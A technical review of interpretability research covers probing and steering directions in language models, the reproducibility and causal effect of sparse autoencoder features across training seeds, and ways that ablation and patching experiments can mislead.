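Grammatical number is a good test because some predictions require it. In "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", a model that prefers "goes" to "go" must use the singular number of "boy" and ignore "keys". Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) used this task in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*. BERT was already known to do it well, so it must use number somewhere, and they could test which encoding it uses.

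Linear probes could tell almost perfectly, at every layer, whether nouns and visible verbs were singular or plural. At the hidden verb's position, this number information built up over roughly the first seven layers. Lasri and colleagues then removed the probes' directions with INLP. Erasing number from the noun damaged BERT's choice of verb up to layer 8, while erasing it from the hidden verb's position did so only after layer 9. Erasure damaged the choice at the same layers where later layers failed to recover the information. We would expect this if BERT moves number information from the noun to the verb's position between those layers and then uses it to choose the verb.

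They also found that some accurate probes had not found the encoding the network uses. The directions learned from nouns had no effect on the choice when removed from the hidden verb, and neither did those learned from verbs when removed from the noun. A probe trained on nouns and verbs together could read number almost perfectly from both, but removing its directions at the hidden verb's position had little effect. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have preferred this probe because it covered more cases.

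These cross-tests also help answer the objection that INLP simply damages the activations. If it did, removing the noun's directions at the verb's position should have harmed performance too. In a further test, Lasri and colleagues blocked the attention connections that can carry information from the noun. Blocking the direct route to the verb reduced accuracy by about 10%, while blocking every route out of the noun reduced it by up to 40%. BERT therefore sends much of the information through other words in the sentence.

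### How cleanly can a probe guide a change?

Instead of deleting grammatical number, one can reverse it, so that a singular subject is encoded as plural. Any conclusion from such an intervention depends on how fully it changed the target property and how well it left other properties alone. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) scores these separately, as completeness and selectivity.

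To measure both, they trained separate "validation" probes on data that played no part in designing the intervention. For a reversal, let $\hat P$ be the validation probe's output afterwards and $P^*$ complete certainty in the opposite value. Then

$$\text{completeness}=1-d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\hat P,P^*),\qquad d_{\mathrm{TV}}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_i|p_i-q_i|$$

When an intervention removes a property, $P^*$ gives every value of that property equal probability, and a constant rescales the score to run from 0 to 1. Selectivity uses the same distance to measure how far a validation probe's prediction about another property moved. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so it is low if either score is low.

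Canby and colleagues used the verb-choice task on BERT. The other property was the grammatical number of a distracting noun such as "keys". The table shows results at the last layer, with each method set to the strength that gave its highest reliability.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Reverses the property using linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
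| FGSM | Reverses it using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Reverses it using a nonlinear probe | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Reverses it using a nonlinear probe | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removes it | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes it | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Making any of these methods stronger eventually damaged the other property. The nonlinear methods, which follow a probe's gradient until the probe's prediction changes, were the most reliable up to layer 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable after that. The more reliable interventions also tended to change BERT's behaviour more. With AlterRep, BERT's accuracy at choosing the right verb fell from 98.6% to nearly zero.

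AlterRep and INLP use the same linear probes, so the large gap between them must come from what they do with the directions. One explanation from Canby and colleagues is that sentences can have plural subjects but not subjects without number. INLP may therefore create activations unlike any the validation probes were trained on, and the probes' predictions for them may be unreliable. The scores in general share this weakness because they rely on one probe to check another. They can confirm that an intervention changed what is decodable, but the network's output is still needed to show whether the change affects the network's behavior.

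*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same scores to Llama 3 8B, a much larger model. The probes were more than 90% accurate on most tasks, but edits based on them were often poor. On the verb-choice data, FGSM scored 0.58 for completeness and 0.33 for selectivity, and PGD scored 0.54 and 0.41. AlterRep did better, with 0.95 and 0.65. On one of the other grammatical tasks, FGSM changed the target property almost perfectly (completeness 0.98) but thoroughly disrupted the other property (selectivity 0.05).

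Khorasani and colleagues propose using the model's own readout instead of a probe. To turn "is" into "are", they move the last activation in the direction that raises the logit of "are" and lowers that of "is" most quickly. This scored 0.94 and 0.81 on the verb-choice data. It's a better way to edit the model, but it doesn't show whether the model normally relies on grammatical number to choose between the two words, because a direction taken from the readout is bound to affect the output either way.

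### Reading and steering in current models

Researchers now often take a direction from a probe and add it to a model's activations to steer its behaviour. The two-unit example shows why the best direction for probing may not be the best for steering. The best probe is $(1,-1)$, because subtracting the second unit cancels the noise in the first. The averages differ along $(1,0)$. If later layers read only the first unit, a push along $(1,0)$ has about 1.4 times the effect of an equally large push along the probe's direction. If they subtract the second unit from the first, as the probe does, the push along the probe's direction has the larger effect by the same factor. So only an experiment can show which direction steers a real model better.

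Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran this experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They built a series of directions between the two extremes:

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the class averages and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within classes. A small $\lambda$ reduces the weight on directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot, which helps a probe. A large $\lambda$ removes this adjustment and leaves $\Delta\mu$. In the two-unit example, the series runs from $(1,-1)$ to $(1,0)$ as $\lambda$ grows. To keep the comparison fair, they measured each direction's steering effect at the strength that caused the same KL divergence on unrelated sentences.

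In all three models, the best direction for detecting truthfulness or sentiment differed from the best direction for steering, which lay closer to the difference between the averages for positive and negative examples. The best probes ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the difference in averages. But for truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect. The same ordering appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property.

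The results for sentiment were less clear. The best probe steered about as well as the difference in averages (99% to 111% of its effect), and directions between the two steered 27% to 56% better. Sadeghi and Becker attribute most of that advantage to using different texts for probing and steering. With matched texts, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen, although the best probe was still not the best steering direction.

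They also steered the models towards answering "I don't know". Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, steering Llama along the probe's direction raised the share of "I don't know" responses by 32 percentage points, while steering along the difference in averages raised it by 44. The two directions did about equally well in the other two models.

A probe direction that steers at 21% of the best available strength still has some causal effect. So does the truth probe's direction in *Decodability is Not Causality*, where removing it flipped 18.1% of the model's answers. These results are evidence against treating a probe's accuracy as a measure of influence, but they don't show that the models make no use of what the probes read. A low steering effect may also matter little if the probe is needed only for monitoring.

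*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a more complete failure to make a model answer correctly more often by steering it along directions associated with success. The seven methods included steering with the probe's own weights, the difference in averages and three trained adapters. All of them changed the outputs, but none consistently improved success on new questions. One adapter raised its reward in training but did no better than a random direction of the same size on 12 new tasks. The tests were small, so they could have missed a modest benefit. There may also be no single direction that makes a model answer correctly, even if one direction shows when it is likely to. For example, a probe could read how difficult a question is, but changing the activation to represent an easy question wouldn't supply the answer.

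Reading and steering also differed when Sadeghi and Becker transferred directions from one model to another. They fitted linear maps between the models' activations on neutral text, then used the maps to transfer both probes and steering directions. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. The transferred steering directions had 44% to 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own direction, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Some of that loss may come from the maps, which fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text. Even so, a researcher who checked only the probes would have overestimated how well the models' directions correspond when used to change behaviour.

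## Do matched sparse-autoencoder features have the same effect?

Researchers use sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, like probe directions, to describe and edit models, and they compare features between models. This assumes that a feature belongs to the model and would reappear in an SAE trained from a different random seed. To check this, researchers usually train a second SAE on the same layer and look for a feature that points in nearly the same direction. But two features that match in direction may still be active on different inputs.

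### Two directions per feature

For an activation $h$, the encoder of a standard SAE computes each feature's strength $z_k$, and the decoder computes the reconstruction $\hat h$:

$$z_k=\max(0,\;w_k\cdot h+\beta_k),\qquad \hat h=b+\sum_k z_k\,d_k$$

Feature $k$ therefore has two directions. The encoder direction $w_k$ determines which activations switch the feature on, and the feature adds the decoder direction $d_k$ to the reconstruction. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, call these a "detector" and a "writer". The bias $\beta_k$ sets how well an activation has to fit the encoder direction before the feature switches on. Another common design, the TopK SAE, keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths and sets the others to zero.

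Ablating feature $k$ subtracts $z_kd_k$ from the activation, so its effect depends on both its encoder and decoder directions. Suppose two features have the same decoder direction, $(1,0)$, and the same bias, $-1$, but their encoder directions are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. On the activation $(1,1)$, the first feature has strength 1 and the second is off. On $(1,-1)$, the second has strength 1 and the first is off. Of these two activations, ablating the first feature therefore changes only $(1,1)$, and ablating the second changes only $(1,-1)$.

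### How many features recur?

An SAE's features have no particular order, so comparing two SAEs requires first matching their features. The standard method is the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in one SAE with a different feature in the other so that the average cosine similarity between paired features is as high as possible.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this matching twice, once on decoder directions and once on encoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both runs matched it to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on one layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When nine SAEs were trained on Pythia from different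 seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some unshared features looked interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatic explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when the feature was active. Its assigned partner responded to characters inside longer words. An interpretable feature can therefore be missing from another SAE trained on the same data.

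Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more optimistic figure in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that about 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Their criterion for a match was looser, requiring only a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. The results also depended heavily on the type of SAE. With the older design, which penalises total feature strength, 81% of features were stable and almost none were unstable, but the SAE explained 83% of the variance in the activations instead of 89%.

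The unstable features also seem to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues replaced GPT-2's activations with SAE reconstructions that left out some of the features. Leaving out stable features damaged next-word prediction much more than leaving out four times as many unstable ones, a ratio they chose because unstable features are active less often. So on average, recurrence is some evidence of causal role, but this test compared whole groups and didn't check whether a feature and its match have the same effect.

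Unstable features may also be different descriptions of the same thing. Their individual directions rarely recur across runs, but together they span much the same subspace each time. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data where 20 of the 100 true directions lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions can describe the same plane, and SAEs trained from different seeds seem to learn different sets.

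Jedryszek and Crook made features recur more often by adding a penalty on the SAE's weights. In TopK SAEs for Pythia 70M, the share of features that met a strict test like Paulo and Belrose's rose from under 2% to about 35%. Steering with a feature also produced the expected change in the text in 13.0% of attempts, up from 6.3%. This doesn't establish that reproducible features are better for controlling behaviour, because the penalty also eliminated about 90% of the features, and the steering figure leaves out 115 of the 300 remaining features sampled, which had no valid explanation. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from having fewer features, so an ordinary SAE of the right size might do as well.

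### Removing a feature and its match

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tests directly whether matched features do the same thing. The experiments use two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which cut an image into patches and produce one activation per patch. Li ablates a feature from one SAE, runs the remaining layers and records how the encoder's output changes. Then Li does the same with the feature's match from an SAE trained with another seed. If $\delta$ is the first change and $\delta'$ the second, the output error is

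$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}$$

with both sums taken over 500 images that played no part in training the SAEs. An error of 0 means that the two ablations do exactly the same thing. A match that had no effect at all would score 1. Li passes a pair if the error is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is no more than half the size of the first change.

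Li used three settings, each with five SAEs. In each setting, Li sampled 128 features from each SAE and matched each feature to one in each of the other four SAEs, giving 2,560 pairs. In the table, a strong match is a pair whose encoder and decoder cosine similarities are both above 0.7.

| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, smaller SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
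| Features active per patch | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs that pass | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Strong matches | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
| Strong matches that pass | 59% | 79% | 89% |
| Weak matches that pass | 0 of 2,048 | 0 of 1,222 | 0 of 544 |

The share of passing pairs varies a lot between settings, but it is always far above chance. When the second SAE had random decoder directions that never changed in training, none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. When the second SAE learned from random data with the same covariances as the real activations, one of 5,120 pairs passed. Li also kept the trained SAEs but paired each feature with a different feature's match, and none of those 4,608 pairs passed. The pattern doesn't depend on the exact cutoff of 0.25 either. Lowering it to 0.1 reduces the lowest share from 12% to 7.5%, raising it to 0.5 increases that share to 16%, and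 the settings stay in the same order.

A strong match is necessary here for features to have the same effect, but it is not sufficient. At DINOv2 layer 6, 208 of the 512 strong matches don't have the same effect, so a researcher who relied on the usual threshold of 0.7 would be wrong about two in five of them.

Li also built an extreme case by copying an SAE and shuffling its encoder directions among the features. Each feature in the copy has the same decoder direction as its original, so their decoder cosine is 1, but it responds to the wrong inputs. None of the 640 pairs passed. This shows that matching decoder directions aren't enough to establish that two features have the same effect. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a severe mismatch, because each encoder direction in Li's SAEs starts out equal to its decoder direction and the two usually remain related.

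Combining features from the second SAE only slightly increases the number of matches that pass. Li fitted a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features to the first feature's contribution. This should work where one-to-one matching fails if the second SAE has split a feature into several narrower ones or uses different axes in the same subspace. The number of passing pairs rose from 304 to 345 at DINOv2 layer 6 and by similar amounts elsewhere. Among weak matches, at most 11 passed in any setting. A subspace can therefore recur without making the effects of individual features recoverable, probably because the features in the second SAE also switch on and off at different times. But Gerasimov and colleagues studied a language model and Li studied vision encoders, so the two results may not describe the same kind of instability.

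### Working through the error

It is possible to calculate exactly how far apart two ablations are at the layer where they take place. Let $z_t$ and $z'_t$ be the strengths of the two features on patch $t$, and let $d$ and $d'$ be their decoder directions, each of length 1. The layer error has the same form as the output error but compares what the two ablations subtract:

$$\frac{\sum_t\lVert z'_td'-z_td\rVert^2}{\sum_t z_t^2}=1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

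Here $c$ is the decoder cosine and $\rho$ is the cosine between the two lists of strengths, which is high when the features are active on the same patches in the same proportions. The ratio $r$ is the matched feature's overall strength divided by the other feature's. Expanding the square gives the formula, with 1 and $r^2$ coming from the squared terms and $-2rc\rho$ from the cross term.

| Pair of features | $r$ | $c$ | $\rho$ | Layer error |
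|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, activity overlaps only partly | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Slightly different direction, nearly the same activity | 1 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.176 |
| Identical except that the match is half as strong | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Identical except that the match is twice as strong | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same direction, never active together | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The first pair looks like a perfect match by decoder direction, but its error is 1, the same as if ablating the match did nothing. The second pair has a lower decoder cosine but easily passes at a threshold of 0.25. The last row is the two-feature example from earlier. Its error is 2 because ablating the match doesn't cause the change that ablating the first feature does, and causes an equally large change elsewhere.

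The formula also shows that a decoder cosine of 0.7 is a lenient standard. For given values of $c$ and $\rho$, the lowest possible error is $1-(c\rho)^2$, which occurs when $r=c\rho$. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore has an error of at least 0.51, even if the two features are always active together. An error of 0.25 or less requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. Counts of recurring features that use a threshold of 0.7 will therefore include many pairs whose edits are quite different.

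### Similarity predicts the outcome well

The failures so far come from using too little similarity data. When Li used both the encoder and decoder directions, the predictions were very good. The cosine rule predicts that a pair will pass if its decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and its encoder cosine is at least 0.71. Li fitted these thresholds in a separate setting and did not change them afterward. The layer rule predicts a pass if the layer error is at most 0.25. Neither rule requires running the layers after the edit.

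| Incorrect predictions out of 2,560 | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, smaller SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicting the more common outcome | 304 (11.9%) | 1,057 (41.3%) | 770 (30.1%) |
| Cosine rule | 57 (2.2%) | 66 (2.6%) | 86 (3.4%) |
| Layer rule | 34 (1.3%) | 23 (0.9%) | 34 (1.3%) |

The cosine rule is wrong about at most 3.4% of pairs, mostly because it rejects pairs that the output test passes. In the three settings, it passes only 4, 1 and 15 pairs that the output test fails. There is little room for improvement, since the output test itself gives different results on the two halves of the images for 1.1% to 1.8% of pairs. Li added the layer rule after seeing the first results, but its advantage persisted on new images and on a second sample of features.

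The cosine rule has a much better record of predicting the effects of ablation than whole-layer scores such as CKA, because it compares two specific edits. If two ablations subtract nearly the same thing from every activation, the later layers receive nearly the same input and will usually produce nearly the same output. A high cosine shows that the effects are alike, but not how large they are or what they do, so two features can match perfectly and both be useless for the task a researcher cares about.

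The later layers can still magnify a small difference. Li found eight pairs on which the layer rule and the output test consistently disagreed, and retested them on a third set of images. One disagreement persisted, with a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451, so the layer rule alone would have wrongly accepted that match. At DINOv2 layer 6, the layer rule takes about a hundredth of a second per pair and the output test takes about a second, so Li suggests screening pairs with the layer rule and running the output test where the final effect matters.

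It is unclear how well these figures apply to language models. Two of the three settings edit the eleventh of twelve layers, which leaves only one layer to magnify a difference. In the third, which edits layer 6, the layer error predicted the output error somewhat less well (a rank correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.98 in the other two). Large language models often have dozens of layers after the edit. Li's SAEs also use the strength penalty, which gave more reproducible features than TopK in the language-model studies.

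### An audit with known answers

Li compares two SAEs without a known list of correct features to check them against. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) built a small artificial network whose input properties were known. The network squeezed 32 properties into 8 dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal trained TopK SAEs on its activations and matched each of the 22 properties to the SAE feature with the closest decoder direction. A property counted as recovered if its absolute cosine similarity with that decoder direction was at least 0.90.

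Bal then tested the matches in two ways. For the ablation test, Bal used inputs where only one property was present, removed the matched feature and checked whether the network's output for that property fell. For the steering test, Bal switched the feature on when the property was absent and checked whether the output rose. Bal calls a match causally inert if the feature is never active when its property is present, because ablating it then can't affect the output.

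In the audit, 17 of the 22 matched features (77%) in a poor SAE were inert, compared with 9% in a good one. The abstract describes the 77% as a share of recovered features, but that can't be right, because only about 11% of properties met the 0.90 recovery threshold in this SAE. When Bal retrained both SAEs with a more strictly controlled procedure, the poor one recovered 18 properties, of which 3 (17%) were inert, and the good one recovered all 22, of which 2 (9%) were inert. The figures from the retrained SAEs are the ones to use for the claim that a geometric match can fail a causal test.

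Even so, some inert matches in the good SAE had cosines above 0.999. These arise because the network sometimes saves space by giving two properties exactly opposite directions, and the SAE then learns one feature for the line they share. The encoder can only produce positive strengths, so the feature responds to one property and never to its opposite. For example, one feature was active on every input that contained property 1 and on none that contained property 8, although it matched both almost perfectly when the sign was ignored.

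The same feature could still steer property 8. Setting its strength to a negative number, which the encoder would never do, raised the output for property 8 about 310 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average. All five inert matches in the second run had this pattern, so a monitoring tool built on one of them would miss the property every time, even though the feature is very effective at producing it.

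These five cases count less against similarity measures than they first appear to, because the true cosine between the feature and property 8 is about −1, and a method that kept the sign would not have counted it as a match. The audit mainly shows that the common shortcut of ignoring the sign is unsafe. Similarity was also informative among the matches that did respond to their properties. The cosine's correlation with the logarithm of how specifically the ablation affected its target was 0.86 in the good SAE and 0.47 in the poor one.

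Bal also tried the method on a published SAE for GPT-2, using 83 concepts such as astronomy and law. With the threshold lowered to 0.5, only seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven was inert. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often matched features are inert. One SAE feature was the closest match for eight concepts, which suggests that many of the closest matches were poor.

### The same token, different effects

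In language models, researchers can also match features by what activates them. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies features that respond to one word and its variants. Such features are easy to pair across SAEs because the word identifies them. Ablating them produced a statistically significant drop in the model's logit for that word in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer.

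The effect of removing a feature depended on which family of SAEs it came from. Cho and colleagues describe GemmaScope and BatchTopK features as causally anchored, meaning that the model did not easily compensate for their removal. With a third family, LlamaScope, the word returned to within twice its original rank 96% to 98% of the time, so a word that had been the model's fifth choice would be tenth or better. One possible explanation is that other parts of the model carry the same information, which is a problem for ablation in general. Changing only the SAEs' activation function reversed the difference, so the activation function doesn't explain the gap, and Cho and colleagues suspect the rest of the training recipe. Two features can therefore have the same label and respond to the same word without being equally necessary.

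The size of what a feature adds doesn't predict its effect either. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) used weights to select features associated with particular tokens, then paired each with another feature at the same layer that had a decoder direction of about the same length. Both features in a pair were active at the same point in the same prompt. Removing the selected features moved the relevant logit by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.12 for their partners.

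### Does one feature have one effect?

Even a single feature can have different effects in different contexts. Ablating it always subtracts the same direction from the activation, scaled by the feature's current strength, but the change in the output also depends on how later layers process the rest of the prompt.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this in Gemma 2 2B. They ablated each feature in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recorded the change in the logits of all possible next tokens. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in context $i$ and there are $n$ contexts, the average agreement is

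$$C=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(\Delta_i,\Delta_j)$$

A feature that always changed the output in the same direction would score 1. A low score has several possible causes, so Hoang and colleagues also checked whether the output changes pointed in opposite directions along one line, formed a few clusters, or stayed within a small number of dimensions.

They first looked at features involved in recalling which country a city is in. Very few had a single direction of effect that was consistent across prompts: 5 of 7,715 in a standard SAE, 14 of 1,167 in a TopK SAE and 6 of 1,750 in a third type. Between 14% and 36% had effects with some simpler structure, usually a few directions instead of one. Most of the rest fitted none of the patterns or were too diffuse to summarise.

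The other group contained features that were active throughout tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt or applying a made-up rule. Of these 239 features, only three had effects along a single direction, and three more had effects within a few dimensions. Yet ablating nine of the 239 together in the TopK SAE reduced accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine comparable features left it at 93.6% on average. A feature that helps with copying has to raise the logit of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so it can serve the same function in each prompt while changing the output differently.

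This variation across contexts doesn't contradict Li's results, because two matched features can have the same effect as each other in every context even if that effect changes from one context to another. That is enough for matching, but the variation is a bigger problem for steering, where researchers often test a feature on a handful of prompts and expect the result to hold for others.

The test is also demanding because it compares changes across the whole vocabulary. Suppose that ablating a feature for France always lowers the logit of "France" by the same amount, but raises "Japan" in one prompt and "Spanish" in another. If the other changes are large, the feature will score poorly even though its effect on "France" is consistent. Someone who only needs to know whether the model will still answer "France" could find the feature much more reliable than its score suggests.

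## When do ablation and patching mislead?

So far, this report has used ablation and patching to check similarity scores, probes and matched features. But they only show how a network behaves after it has been altered, and researchers usually use them to draw conclusions about how the unaltered network works. Interventions can mislead in several known ways, most of which have at least a partial remedy.

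### Activations the network never produces

Suppose a layer has two units and its activations fill a disc of radius $r$. Measured from the centre, one input's activation is at $(r,0)$ and another's is at $(0,r)$. If a researcher patches the first unit's value from the first input into the second input's activation, the result is $(r,r)$. Each unit has a value that it takes on some ordinary input, but the combination is $r\sqrt2$ from the centre, outside the disc.

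Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that if a network's normal activations fill a convex shape, patching some of the units can produce activations outside it, unless the shape is a box whose sides line up with the units. Training fits the later layers to activations inside the shape, so their response to anything outside it may be poor evidence of how the network normally works.

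Grant and colleagues then checked three common methods on language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions, and distributed alignment search (DAS). Like Model Alignment Search, DAS patches some coordinates of a learned rotation, but within a single network. For all three methods, the earth mover's distance between natural and altered activations, which is roughly how far the points in one set must move to match the other, was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. Other interventions, such as setting whole streams to zero, as in *Ablate and Rescue*, or multiplying a feature's strength by 15, may move activations much further from natural ones.

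An unusual activation can be harmless. If the next weights $W$ map the change $v$ to zero, then $W(h+v)=Wh$, and the rest of the network receives the same input as it would without the change. But $v$ can still alter the individual products that are summed to give $Wh$, which matters if the claim is about one of those products.

Grant and colleagues illustrate the harmful kind, which they call pernicious, with a small network that answers A if the sum of three ReLU units is positive. Each class has two possible inputs. To change the answer from B to A, they add the difference between the two classes' average activations at the previous layer.

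| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first input, after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second input, after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both B inputs now give the answer A, but this apparent success is misleading for the first one, whose answer comes entirely from unit 3, which no ordinary input switches on. Grant and colleagues point out that the answer A disappears when the altered activation is moved to the nearest mixture of class-A activations. But that mixture is the midpoint of the two class-A activations, a point the network doesn't classify as A, so this check is less convincing than it sounds.

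The damage may also appear only in a different context. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, whose score rises with a separately supplied number. With natural activations, the network can't answer C until this number passes 1.25. After the change, it answers C for the first B input once the number passes 0.75, so an experimenter who tested only numbers up to 0.75 would miss the damage.

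Their proposed remedy is an extra penalty while DAS learns its rotation. For each patched activation $\hat h$, they average natural activations that already have the intended combination of values, call the result $h_{\text{CL}}$, and add

$$\tfrac12\lVert\hat h-h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2-\tfrac12\cos(\hat h,h_{\text{CL}})$$

to the training loss. In the language model, a small weight on this penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without making the patches less accurate. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on a version of the penalty alone gave a distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and both methods were over 99% accurate. Rotations with smaller distances also worked better on classes outside their training set.

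The penalty discourages both harmless and harmful changes, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no reliable way to tell the two apart. They recommend that researchers report how far an intervention moves activations and repeat the intervention in varied contexts.

### Backups and counterweights

Ablating a part can have little effect even when the part has a large role, because later parts may make up for the loss. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect in 2023, after finding that later layers compensated for an ablated one in the language model Chinchilla 7B. Researchers have since tried to find the parts that compensate and explain how they do it.

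The best-studied case is GPT-2 small completing a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, which are parts of a transformer that move information between words, help write the correct name. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the average gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John" fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight other heads, which earlier researchers had identified as backups, increased their direct contribution to the gap from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

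To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure each candidate's effect twice, once with the main parts in place and once after removing them. If $z_M$ is the list of logits after ablating the set $M$, and $\mathcal E$ is the size of a change in the output, then the score for candidate $u$ and main set $S$ is

$$\mathcal E\big(z_S-z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big)-\mathcal E\big(z_\varnothing-z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

A part that matters equally in both conditions scores zero. Gong and colleagues prove that measuring parts one at a time in the intact model can't replace this comparison, because a fully dormant backup may look identical to a useless part.

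In GPT-2, a randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, against 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed sets of three other heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are removed and not just on how much damage this does. The method did less well in 12 tests covering four mechanisms, where its scores agreed with a direct measure of repair 11 times but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. It is probably more useful for finding candidate backups than for estimating how much each one compensates.

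These results suggest that backups switch on when something fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they were active all along. They studied four language models deciding whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly over half of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, Ahmad and colleagues varied their signal along a scale, or dose, $\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$ a neuron has its normal value, at $\lambda=-1$ it has its value on a matched statement with the opposite answer, and at $\lambda=0$ it is halfway between. They then measured how much each later direction $r$ contributed to the correct verdict and fitted a straight line:

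$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

A part that switches on only after a failure should have a flat response followed by a sudden rise. But Ahmad and colleagues found that straight lines fitted the data well, and lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at other doses with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91. Of 81 later directions, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, which means that the direction contributes more as the original signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call such directions counterweights. One counterweight in Gemma 2 9B contributed −2.1 in the intact model and +3.9 when they pushed the dose well past full reversal.

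"Dormant" seems too strong for GPT-2's backups, which already contributed 0.57 to the gap before anything was removed. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads from the GPT-2 task and found that seven followed a straight line with a negative slope, so the account doesn't cover the other three. The results from the larger models come from one task and from directions chosen because they promote or suppress words about truth, so the share of counterweights may be quite different for other tasks or directions.

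On either account, the measured effect of an ablation is the damage from losing the part minus whatever later parts add back. Freezing the later parts at their normal values can separate the two. When Gong and colleagues froze the eight known backups after removing the main heads, the gap fell by a further 0.57. But freezing combines activations from two different runs, so it may create a state the network never produces.

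### Contrast and level

Patching and ablation can disagree even when no part compensates for another. Heimersheim and Nanda's examples of necessity and sufficiency involved parts that depend on each other, but Khemais (2026) proves in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* that the two tests can also disagree when the parts' contributions simply add up.

Let a network answer A if a score $s$ is positive and B if it is negative. Part $i$ contributes $\beta_i\alpha_i(x)$ to the score, where $\alpha_i(x)$ is its activity on input $x$ and $\beta_i$ is its weight in the readout. Take an input $x_A$ with the answer A and an input $x_B$ with the answer B. The two interventions on $x_B$ change the score by

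$$\text{patching from }x_A:\ \beta_i\big(\alpha_i(x_A)-\alpha_i(x_B)\big),\qquad \text{ablating}:\ -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B)$$

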